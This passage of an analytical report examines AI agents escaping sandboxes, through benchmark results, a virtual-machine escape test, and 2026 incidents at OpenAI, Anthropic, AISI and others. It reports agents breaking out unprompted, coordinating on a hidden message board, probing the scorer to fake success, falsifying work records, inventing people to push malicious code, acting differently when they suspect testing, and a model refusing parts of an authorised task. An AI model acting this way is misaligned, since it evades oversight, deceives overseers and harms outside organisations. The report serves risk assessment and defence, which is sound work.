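Agents with larger budgets sometimes damaged the sandbox so badly while trying to escape that they could no longer run commands. Marchand and colleagues found 75 such failed runs among the newer models. The whole virtual machine stopped responding in 18 of them, and only the container or its management software stopped responding in the other 57. The damage typically came early in the run. First-round agents did not cause such crashes, probably because their runs were shorter and they rarely reached the complicated attacks that lead to them.

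The researchers count a sandbox crash as a failure, because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. This is reasonable for estimating the risk of a quiet escape, but it probably understates what Mythos Preview could do, since all 14 of its failures were crashes. Success on the harder tasks levelled off at high budgets, and the researchers can't tell whether the models had reached their limits or had crashed too many sandboxes.

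Watching for crashes would have been a poor way for an operator to detect escapes by Mythos Preview. All 90 of its runs ended in an escape or a crash, and escapes outnumbered crashes by more than five to one.

### Three attempts on a virtual machine

All the planted weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench were in containers. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test of a virtual machine with no planted weaknesses. A researcher at the security firm asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in computer security, to read a file on the host. The virtual machine used QEMU and KVM on a Linux development computer. InfoQ reported the test in September. Trail of Bits had early access to the model through a joint project with OpenAI to strengthen open-source software, so the firm was not fully independent of the model's maker.

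Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first is doubtful. In that case, the host froze after about an hour. The agent had found that the kernel was vulnerable to Januscape, a flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier, and had tried an exploit it had written itself. The researcher said the exploit "didn't land cleanly" but had no doubt that it would have worked after more revision. That may be right, but Kim's published code for the flaw could also do no more than freeze the host.

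The researcher then installed the latest kernel for Debian 12, the version of Linux on the host. Debian 12 was an older release that still received security updates but few other changes. This time the agent escaped, using two flaws in a library that gives virtual machines network access. The library's developers had already fixed both. One flaw had a CVE number, but its fix hadn't reached Debian 12. The other flaw had no CVE number, so nobody at Debian had a clear reason to treat its fix as urgent.

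For the last round, the researcher built the newest versions of QEMU and the library by hand and left out every feature the virtual machine didn't need. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours and escaped again, using four flaws, three of which were zero-days. The kernel's developers had fixed the fourth without recognising it as a security problem, so Debian's kernel still contained it. When Trail of Bits published its account, two of the zero-days had no fix.

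The agent found three more previously unknown flaws that it did not use. One was less reliable than the route it chose, one could only disrupt QEMU, and one was in a display feature the researcher had switched off. It also tried a known flaw in the host's printing software, but a separate Linux security feature blocked the attempt. Switching off unneeded features and adding a second layer of restrictions therefore helped, but didn't prevent the escape.

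The researcher mainly restarted the computer when it froze and updated its software between rounds. The agent abandoned approaches that failed, looked up code and research papers, and built small experiments to test its ideas. Trail of Bits doesn't report how many tokens the agent used or what the run cost, so readers can't compare this escape with a bounty on price.

### How far the virtual machine result extends

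Trail of Bits tested one machine, whose owner had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent noticed this and tried to exploit it, but the results were too unreliable to use. According to the firm, the final escape relied on software flaws, so the missing protections probably mattered less than they first seem to.

The agent's starting point may have mattered more. The researcher expected crashes and didn't want to lose the agent's work, so the agent ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there. This setup made cheating possible, although the researcher could check the finished exploit for it. It also let the agent continue after crashes that would have ended its run if it had been inside the virtual machine. Each time the host froze, a person restarted it and the agent carried on. An operator who noticed a host freezing repeatedly would presumably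 investigate instead, so the test measures what an agent can achieve when nobody does.

Trail of Bits also tested the agent against Firecracker. The agent again froze the computer, using kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the upstream code, but it didn't escape. The firm considers Firecracker a substantially harder target but says the agent might have succeeded with more time. It doesn't say how long the agent had. Researchers soon used a Linux flaw called PwnEscape to break out of Firecracker, which qualifies the result, as described in iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

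### Poor maintenance or a weak boundary

The security writer Bruce Schneier took the test as evidence against relying on virtual machines, writing in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) that "It won't work". InfoQ read the same results differently, concluding in its headline that virtual machines and operating systems need better maintenance. If InfoQ is right, the test exposed how slowly an old version of Linux received updates, and virtualization itself is more secure than Trail of Bits suggests.

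The first two rounds support InfoQ's reading. Every flaw the agent used in them already had a fix somewhere, as did the printing flaw it didn't use, and a host with all those fixes would have stopped those attacks. Even one of the zero-days in the last round was partly a maintenance problem. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer, as saying that the feature containing it was only needed for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 and should be retired.

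But an operator who had installed every existing fix would still have had three flaws that nobody knew about. Trail of Bits also doubts that operators can keep up, because agents can now turn a published fix into an exploit for a specific machine before the slower distributions deliver the fix.

The agent never escaped from a fully updated host, which leaves a gap in this argument. In the last round, QEMU and the network library were up to date, but the kernel was still Debian's, and the escape used a flaw that a newer kernel would not have had. The agent found six unknown flaws in about half a day, so it might well have found a replacement for the fourth link in its chain, but it might also have got stuck, as it did with Firecracker. Repeating the last round with the newest kernel would have been a much better test of virtualization.

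A more hopeful interpretation is that if maintainers run the same agents against their own code and fix what they find, each later agent will face a sandbox that is harder to escape. Trail of Bits reported the six previously unknown flaws to the developers, who had fixed two by the time it published. As with Chrome, though, nobody knows how many flaws remain.

### Small budgets against hardened containers

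The computer security company Escape ran a test on a much smaller budget, with a limit of $2 per attempt. Its own research scientist wrote the article about the test, which Escape paid Help Net Security to publish on 8 December 2026. The test put four Claude models in 11 containers, for 63 runs in all. Nine containers were misconfigured, and Escape believed the other two were sound. One of those two used a hardened set-up of runc, and the other added gVisor. Escape told the models that this was an authorised exercise and where the target file was, but not how to reach it or which container they were in.

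Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 each escaped from all eight of the easier misconfigured containers, and only Opus 5.5 escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from only the five easiest, each on its first attempt, in under four minutes and for under 30 cents. Sonnet 5 escaped from each of those five in less than a minute.

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an escape. Haiku's price per token was a quarter of Opus 5.5's, but its total bill for ten containers was more than twice Sonnet 5's, and it escaped from three fewer. A model that works out the problem sooner may use so few tokens that it costs less overall.

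No model escaped from either of the hardened containers. The same agents had escaped from misconfigured ones within minutes, which suggests that careful configuration helps. The result is much weaker evidence that runc and gVisor are themselves secure. Opus 5 made three passes through ten of the containers. If the other three models made one pass each, which fits the total of 63 runs, the two hardened containers faced only 12 attempts between them. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent, using a one-sided 95 per cent limit. For gVisor alone, with six attempts, it could be as high as 39 per cent.

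The attempts were also cheap and brief. At $2 each, all 12 could have cost at most $24, while companies have paid tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a single working escape. The stronger models stopped after trying seven to 22 things when they couldn't solve a container. Opus 5's 30 runs took 81 minutes in total, or under three minutes each on average. The Trail of Bits agent worked for about 12 hours in its last round and found nothing usable for much of that time. Nobody could have expected a three-minute attempt to find a zero-day in gVisor, regardless of how secure its code was.

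### The falling cost of finding a flaw

A fixed dollar budget limits an agent less as models improve. After the $350 search for a flaw in Chrome's V8 failed, Xint gave later models the same task. The flaw was too recent to have been in their training data. Xint reports that models found it for $43 in July 2026 and for $4.24 in September.

The cost of finding the flaw fell tenfold in about two months. At that rate, it would halve roughly every 18 days, but two successful searches for one flaw are too few to support a forecast. The initial $350 was spent without finding the flaw, so the cost of a successful search at that time is unknown. It could have been $400 or $40,000, or the model might never have found the flaw. Xint also tested seven models and highlighted the cheapest success. An attacker who didn't know in advance which model would do best would have had to spend more.

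The result still matters for the sandbox tests because if Escape repeated its experiment a year later with the same $2 limit, agents could do considerably more with the money. A container that held in December 2026 might not hold again. The limit would need to fall with the cost of the work to keep the two experiments comparable.

### Whether an agent tries

All the agents in the tests above had instructions to escape. The researchers also told several of them that they had permission. SandboxEscapeBench tells the model that it is working for an ethical security company and may do anything necessary to complete the challenge. This is the right design for measuring ability, because a model that could escape but didn't try would otherwise appear unable to.

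Even so, some models refused parts of the task. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27 per cent of its runs, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. It stopped before using up its budget in 92 per cent of its failures, and about 46 per cent of its runs contained language refusing some part of the task, often until somebody confirmed that it had permission. Marchand and colleagues attribute many of the GPT models' failures to such refusals. Opus 4.5 almost never refused and kept working until its budget ran out. The 27 per cent figure therefore understates GPT-5.2's ability to escape, and an attacker with a more persuasive story might get the same model to escape considerably more often.

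Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 measured inclination instead. The company placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox that was easy to leave and recorded how often it used credentials or files from outside. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), it did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, so the fall must come from a change in what the model chose to do.

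That change may be smaller in real use than in the test, because models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

The model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks for signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity. cheema (2026) examines the results in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, a judge model linked the suspicion to a specific choice by the audited model in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

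How much Mythos 5.2 improved on Mythos 5 could depend on the missing estimate. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43 per cent of the sandbox scenarios as tests and never left the sandbox in those, its violation rate in the remaining 57 per cent would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4 per cent, which is still far below Mythos 5's 39 per cent. But if it recognised 90 per cent of the scenarios, the rate in the rest could be as high as 31 per cent, and most of the apparent improvement might disappear. The 43 per cent comes from different tests, so it may not apply to the sandbox scenarios. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

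The bias could also make the 3.1 per cent figure too high. A model that recognises an artificial scenario may treat a way out of the sandbox as part of a game and take it, when it would not do so on a real company's computers. Without a comparison between scenarios the model believes are real and ones it believes are tests, the direction of the error is unknown.

Mythos Preview escaped from 84 per cent of weak containers when told to, and Mythos 5.2 left a weak sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios in Anthropic's test. Multiplying these figures would not measure any actual risk, because they come from different models and different sandboxes. An agent's inclination to escape also depends on who controls it. If a user orders it to escape, or an outsider hijacks it, the rate at which it would have misbehaved on its own hardly matters.

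### The results compared

No published test combines a large budget with a correctly configured and fully updated sandbox. Escape tested containers of this kind, but only for a few minutes at a time. Trail of Bits gave its agent half a day, but the host's kernel was missing available fixes. The table shows how much of the evidence comes from sandboxes with a known weakness.

| Boundary | Condition | Budget per run | Result | Source |
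|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Planted misconfigurations (levels 1 and 2) | 2.5 million tokens | GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped in almost every run | Marchand and colleagues |
| Container | Planted weaknesses, mostly known flaws (level 3) | 2.5 million tokens | GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped in 40% of runs | Marchand and colleagues |
| Container | Planted known flaws (levels 4 and 5) | 2.5 million tokens | No escapes | Marchand and colleagues |
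| Container | All 18 planted weaknesses | 100 million tokens | Mythos Preview escaped in 76 of 90 runs; the other 14 crashed the sandbox | Marchand and colleagues |
| Container | Eight easier misconfigurations | $2 | Three models escaped from all eight, Haiku from five | Help Net Security |
| Container | Ninth, hardest misconfiguration | $2 | Only Opus 5.5 escaped | Help Net Security |
| Container: hardened runc | No known weakness | $2 | No escapes | Help Net Security |
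| Container: gVisor | No known weakness | $2 | No escapes | Help Net Security |
| Virtual machine: QEMU/KVM | Kernel missing a recent fix | About 1 hour | Host froze; Trail of Bits counts it as an escape | Trail of Bits |
| Virtual machine: QEMU/KVM | Latest Debian 12 kernel, older network library | Not given | Escaped through flaws already fixed upstream | Trail of Bits |
| Virtual machine: QEMU/KVM | Newest QEMU and network library, Debian 12 kernel | About 12 hours | Escaped with three zero-days and one flaw already fixed upstream | Trail of Bits |
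| MicroVM: Firecracker | Kernel missing upstream fixes | Not given | Host froze, no escape | Trail of Bits |
| Deliberately weakened sandbox | Test of inclination | Not given | Mythos 5.2 went outside in 3.1% of scenarios, Mythos 5 in 39% | Help Net Security |

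## Incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

In the controlled tests, researchers told the agents to escape. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI left their sandbox without being told to and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 7 August, Anthropic, AISI and Meta had disclosed that agents had acted against real people or companies during tests, and a security firm had reported a milder case involving a Chinese model. Most of these cases began with a badly configured test environment, but the most serious one did not.

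### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working exploit. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the agents in containers without direct internet access and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted.

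Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, with no way to communicate with the others.

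The best independent account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board on the package server, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later joined the attack. Most ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

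In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could pass off a fake success as real. The attack did not improve their scores. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

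More than one boundary failed. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. It got out through the package server instead, using a previously unknown flaw. The server was allowed to connect to the internet to fetch software.

From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour.

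### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The table follows the dates in its two August reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents on the package server | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, one OpenAI team saw messages and some of the internet access |
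| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the package server | An alert came the next day; responders let the test continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded the package server | An alert came on 5 July; OpenAI took the server offline |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nothing reported |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took over a cluster of OpenAI's own machines | An alert came the same day; by 20 July OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

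The alerts in June and early July worked, but OpenAI misjudged what they meant. After the 5 July alert, it removed the exposed credentials, blocked the flaw it knew about, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents got back on the internet a day later through a different flaw. The people handling the July alert also didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May.

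OpenAI took 11 days from 8 July to notice the July escape, and 54 days from the first internet access on 26 May to understand what was happening. Hugging Face was faster, taking at most five days from the first intrusion to public disclosure.

The alert of 19 July came from the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, not directly from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Without that intrusion, OpenAI might have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, whose investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package server.

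Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own machines. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it halted the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. On 25 July it stopped all use of the internal model that had driven the attack. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

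Cleaning up was difficult partly because the agents had left behind material from the earlier intrusion. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used some of it to regain administrator access to the package server. Agents also tested ways to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. These entries were all small trials, and the researchers saw no agent succeed in altering the original record. According to OpenAI, none of this affected the logs that its monitors read.

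OpenAI is the only source for most of this timeline. Its agreement with the outside investigators excluded the safeguards and the company's response from their review, and the investigators didn't check OpenAI's report.

### One testing company, three AI developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. All six took place in, or in contact with, an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

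The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the registry's own security removed it.
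- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The operational failure is hard to dispute, because a closed connection would have prevented all three incidents. But the open connection explains only how Claude reached those systems, not why Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after eventually recognising that the system was real.

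The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so Anthropic took roughly 12 to 16 weeks to find it. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. The transcripts were already available, but nobody had searched them for such incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring and hardened its sandboxes.

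Meta said in a statement to the press that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident after the technology news site The Information revealed it. The Information also reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered the victim's internal systems. Meta had not confirmed that claim or released a full incident report, according to ComplexDiscovery. On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question the company's sandboxing, its real-time detection of unusual behaviour and its rules for testing models with reduced safeguards.

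OpenAI's models had been tested in the same environment. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of them had exploited a real website during a test run by Irregular, again because a fictional target shared the site's name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that these later disclosures all concern the issue Anthropic had already made public. Three AI developers therefore reported largely the same mistake, and counting each announcement separately would overstate how many test environments had failed.

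But Irregular may be simplifying in the other direction. It traces the problem to a single test scenario. That fits the cases of mistaken identity, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents, so the open connection must have affected at least two other scenarios.

### Two arguments about what counts as an escape

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but they were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

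AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. That is correct under the definition used here, because the sandbox wasn't meant to block the internet, but the distinction matters little to the maintainer. AISI had granted internet access for a particular purpose, but no technical limit restricted the agents to that purpose. In some runs, misconfigured instructions also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI doubts that this explains all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

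The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring alerted AISI's security team to unusual data transfers, and within an hour the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI had no system designed to watch the test as it ran, and it is now adding one.

The last of the summer's disclosures came from the American start-up Frontier Security, which had been testing the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the sandbox's internet connection open. Kimi found the test's answers online and copied them, but did not hack anyone.

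Frontier Security had used AISI's testing software. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* that Frontier blames the escape on the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blames the way Frontier configured the test. AISI has the better explanation of how Kimi got out. Frontier's point concerns why the model took the opportunity, and it doesn't distinguish Kimi much from other models, because Anthropic's models had their normal safety training and did considerably worse things with an open connection.

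ComplexDiscovery argues that Kimi's case wasn't an escape, and Irregular told Reuters the same about its own. Both seem to reserve the word for an agent that breaks something. The broader definition used here includes these cases because the agents reached a network that the operators had meant to keep them off. Losing data through an open connection harms an operator as much as losing it through an exploit.

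### The incidents by cause

The table sorts the incidents by how the boundary failed. "Permitted channel" means the agent misused access it was supposed to have. The OpenAI incident is split into three because its agents got past different boundaries in different ways. The table also includes an earlier case from Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). In that test, Anthropic had told Mythos Preview to try to escape, and a researcher learned from an unexpected email that it had succeeded.

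| Incident | Way of failure | Time to detection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internet access and attack on Hugging Face, from 8 July | Zero-day | 11 days (OpenAI); at most 5 days from first intrusion (Hugging Face) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: escape from a container on the package server, 19 July | Known flaw | Same day | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: first messages between agents, from 12 May | Permitted channel | About 2 weeks until one team saw them | OpenAI |
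| Anthropic: three incidents at Irregular | Misconfiguration | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: incident at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Not given | OpenAI |
| Meta: incident at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Not given | The News |
| AISI: hacking exercise | Permitted channel | About 3 days | AISI |
| Moonshot: Kimi K3 | Misconfiguration | Not given | The Next Web |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, April | Exploit, kind not given | Not given | Tech Newsday |

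Misconfigured test environments account for only some of the incidents, namely the cases at Irregular and the Kimi K3 case. AISI's connection was open by design. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents used at least four previously unknown flaws in the package server at one time or another, and two more in Hugging Face's own systems.

OpenAI could have made the attack harder with better settings and faster updates, but these wouldn't have removed the zero-days from the package server. It had given many agents the same credentials for that server, which let them share a message board, and it ran a kernel with a published flaw for which an exploit was already public. The agents still got out after OpenAI tightened its settings on 5 and 6 July.

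Very few of these incidents needed an exploit that somebody might have paid for. Of the nine incidents, including the one in April and counting Anthropic's three separately, only the attack on Hugging Face clearly depended on zero-days. Mythos Preview may be a second case, since Anthropic described its exploit as moderately sophisticated. Even at OpenAI, the flaws that let agents onto the internet were in a package server, and such flaws have no public price. No agent is known to have reached the internet by breaking a hypervisor, the kind of escape for which Google has paid $250,000.

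The incidents show that agents will take these routes during real work without anyone suggesting it. But they are a poor guide to how often each route would matter elsewhere, because nearly all came from tests in which the agent's job was to hack something and the developer had switched off safeguards. In OpenAI's later experiments, the settings it uses for paying customers reduced agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The cluster of disclosures in July and August doesn't show a sudden rise in escapes. Anthropic's earliest incident was already three months old and came to light only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

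### What the published run counts allow

Anthropic is the only developer to have published an exact number of runs for a large body of tests, which allows a rough estimate of its models' escape rate. Six of 141,006 runs escaped, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six attacked the same company for the same reason, so it is safer to count those four as one incident. That leaves three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs, with a 95 per cent interval of about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

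This range accounts only for chance, and there are two reasons to think the real risk was higher. First, Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude broke into a real system, which leaves out escapes in which Claude reached the internet but did no damage. Second, the total covers runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them had an open connection. If 1,000 did, the rate for those runs would be 0.6 per cent, about 140 times the headline figure. Irregular's own estimate, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, has the same weakness and doesn't include a total.

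AISI's figures are much higher. It recorded misconduct through a permitted channel in ten of 122 runs, or 8 per cent, with an interval of 4 to 15 per cent. For Mythos 5 alone, it was nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. All of these agents had an open connection and a difficult task. Some also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent and the true interval is wider. These figures can't serve as escape rates because the channel was permitted, but they suggest that Anthropic's low figure may conceal a higher rate in the runs where Claude had both a way out and a reason to take it.

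For OpenAI, only rough bounds are possible. If "tens of thousands" of agents means between 20,000 and 100,000, then 0.7 to 3.5 per cent of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few agents found the flaws and the credentials, and hundreds of others learned of them from the message board, so these percentages don't measure each agent's chance of getting out by itself. When agents can share what they find, the operator's risk depends mostly on whether any one of them succeeds.

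These figures exclude escapes that nobody noticed. A count of Anthropic's incidents based on victims' reports would have been zero, because two of the three organisations that Claude broke into did not know until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not reached the third when it published.

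## Estimating protection from prices and counts

Incident reports miss escapes that nobody notices, and tests cover only the sandboxes that researchers choose to attack. Market prices for exploits could supply some of the missing information, because the people who trade exploits know about flaws that never appear in public records. The idea of using these prices to measure security is more than 20 years old, but it needs several corrections before it applies to an AI agent.

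### Price as a measure of security

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed judging a system by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. The idea comes from cryptography, where analysts estimate what an attacker would need to spend to break a code with the best available tools and methods. Software makers have little reason to pay for security that customers can't see, and a dollar figure would let customers compare products.

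A purchase sets an upper limit on the cost of breaking a system. If a researcher sells an exploit for $50,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same amount. An unclaimed reward sets a lower limit. Suppose the system's maker offers $50,000 for every new flaw and fixes each one that researchers report. Once the reports stop, nobody seems able to find another flaw for less than $50,000. To avoid overpaying, the maker can start with a small reward and raise it gradually, since a researcher who holds out for more risks losing the money to somebody else.

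KVM had no public escape by the end of 2025, so Schechter's argument would have put the cost of breaking it at no less than Google's $250,000 reward. Researchers then found four flaws within months. The estimate may have been right for the tools of 2025, but a lower limit of this kind holds only while the searchers and their tools stay the same. It also assumes that nobody else pays more than the reward. A researcher who can escape Chrome's sandbox may ignore Google's reward if a broker offers several times as much.

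### What the buyer pays for

An agent has no use for much of what an exploit's buyer pays for. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated the labour in a typical exploit at about $30,000. They assumed a salary of $150,000, overheads of 40 per cent, about a month to find the flaw and another 22 days to build the exploit. At the time, most exploits for the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000.

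Some of the difference comes from searches that find nothing, which the $30,000 leaves out, and from finished exploits that don't sell. One team told Ablon and Bogart that 99 per cent of its exploits went to customers, while another said about half did. If half sell, each sale has to cover the labour for two exploits, or $60,000, which is already within the usual price range.

In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) draws on talks by the exploit developer Mark Dowd to argue that maintenance is the most underestimated part of an exploit's price. Every update to the target may break the exploit, and within 12 to 18 months, maintaining an exploit for the best-defended products costs more than finding and building it did. Brokers also take a cut, which two former middlemen put at 15 to 17 per cent. Buyers usually can't inspect an exploit before paying, according to d'Antoine, so they are presumably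 paying for the seller's reputation as well.

Prices also depend on who is buying, even when the cost of breaking the target is the same. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, one US agency offered $50,000 to $80,000 for Charlie Miller's Linux exploit, depending on the terms, while another agency offered only $10,000 for it.

An agent trying to leave its sandbox needs an exploit that works once, on a machine whose software it can often identify. The exploit must be somewhat reliable, because a failed attempt can crash the sandbox and end the run. But the agent doesn't need exclusive rights, support or a version that works after next month's update, so it can skip much of the work that makes exploits expensive.

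### One exploit, many targets

Cost to break has another weakness, which Schechter conceded in a footnote. A system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 only if the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, turned this into a formula. They imagined a thief who uses a secret flaw on one victim after another until somebody discovers the flaw and fixes it. The exploit is worth

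(*s* × *L* − *c* × *F*) ÷ *d*

where *s* is the chance that a theft succeeds, *L* is the value of the loot, *c* is the chance of conviction, *F* is the penalty in money, and *d* is the chance that each use exposes the flaw and leads to a fix.

Suppose each theft yields $10,000, succeeds 90 per cent of the time and carries no risk of conviction, so that it is worth $9,000 on average. If each use has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the flaw, the exploit is worth $180,000 over its life. At 10 per cent it is worth $90,000. A $100,000 exploit would therefore lose money in the second case but pay for itself in the first, even though no single victim has close to $100,000 to steal. So an operator with little worth stealing isn't safe behind a boundary that is expensive to break if thousands of other hosts use the same one.

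The formula doesn't apply to a thief who automates the attack and hits every target before anyone can prepare a fix, because *d* no longer matters. Agents are well suited to such attacks. At OpenAI, a few agents found a way out and hundreds of others used it at almost no extra cost.

### What an agent pays

Schechter and Smith assume that thieves won't attack if they expect to lose money. An agent acting on its own has no money to lose. It risks being stopped, and its attack uses computation, but the operator whose sandbox it attacks usually pays for that computation. A limit on tokens or running time is therefore also a security measure.

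The agent's easiest route often has no market price. Marchand and colleagues recount a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1 model, during a hacking test, found a misconfigured service on the test's host and used it to read protected files. The market price of a zero-day in the same container would have been irrelevant to how well those files were protected.

Buyers of stolen information make a similar choice. Ellis notes that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor whose documents leaked in 2024, charged $10,000 to $75,000 per compromised email account, far less than brokers offer for a full attack on a phone. Its customers were buying access and had no reason to care whether i-Soon got it with a zero-day or a stolen password.

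The price of an exploit is an upper limit on an agent's cost only under fairly strict conditions. Somebody must have paid that price for a working exploit against the same software and settings, from a starting position like the agent's. The agent must also be able to develop the exploit as cheaply as the seller did, or have a backer who would buy it. Google's $250,000 payment for Januscape comes close to meeting these conditions for hosts that allowed nested virtualization before the fix. A broker's advertised maximum doesn't, because it isn't evidence that anyone paid that amount.

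The price of a sandbox escape doesn't set a lower limit on the effort an agent would need to escape. A high price shows that human experts found the work hard or that buyers badly wanted the result, but an agent may have cheaper labour, better tools or an easier way out.

### Zero-days before AI

The RAND study is the best historical baseline for zero-days. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group they call BUSBY, and used 127 of them to estimate how long a flaw stays secret after the group discovers it.

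The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years and a median of about 5.1. A quarter became public within 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The researchers compared types of flaw, operating systems, and open and closed source code, but found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret.

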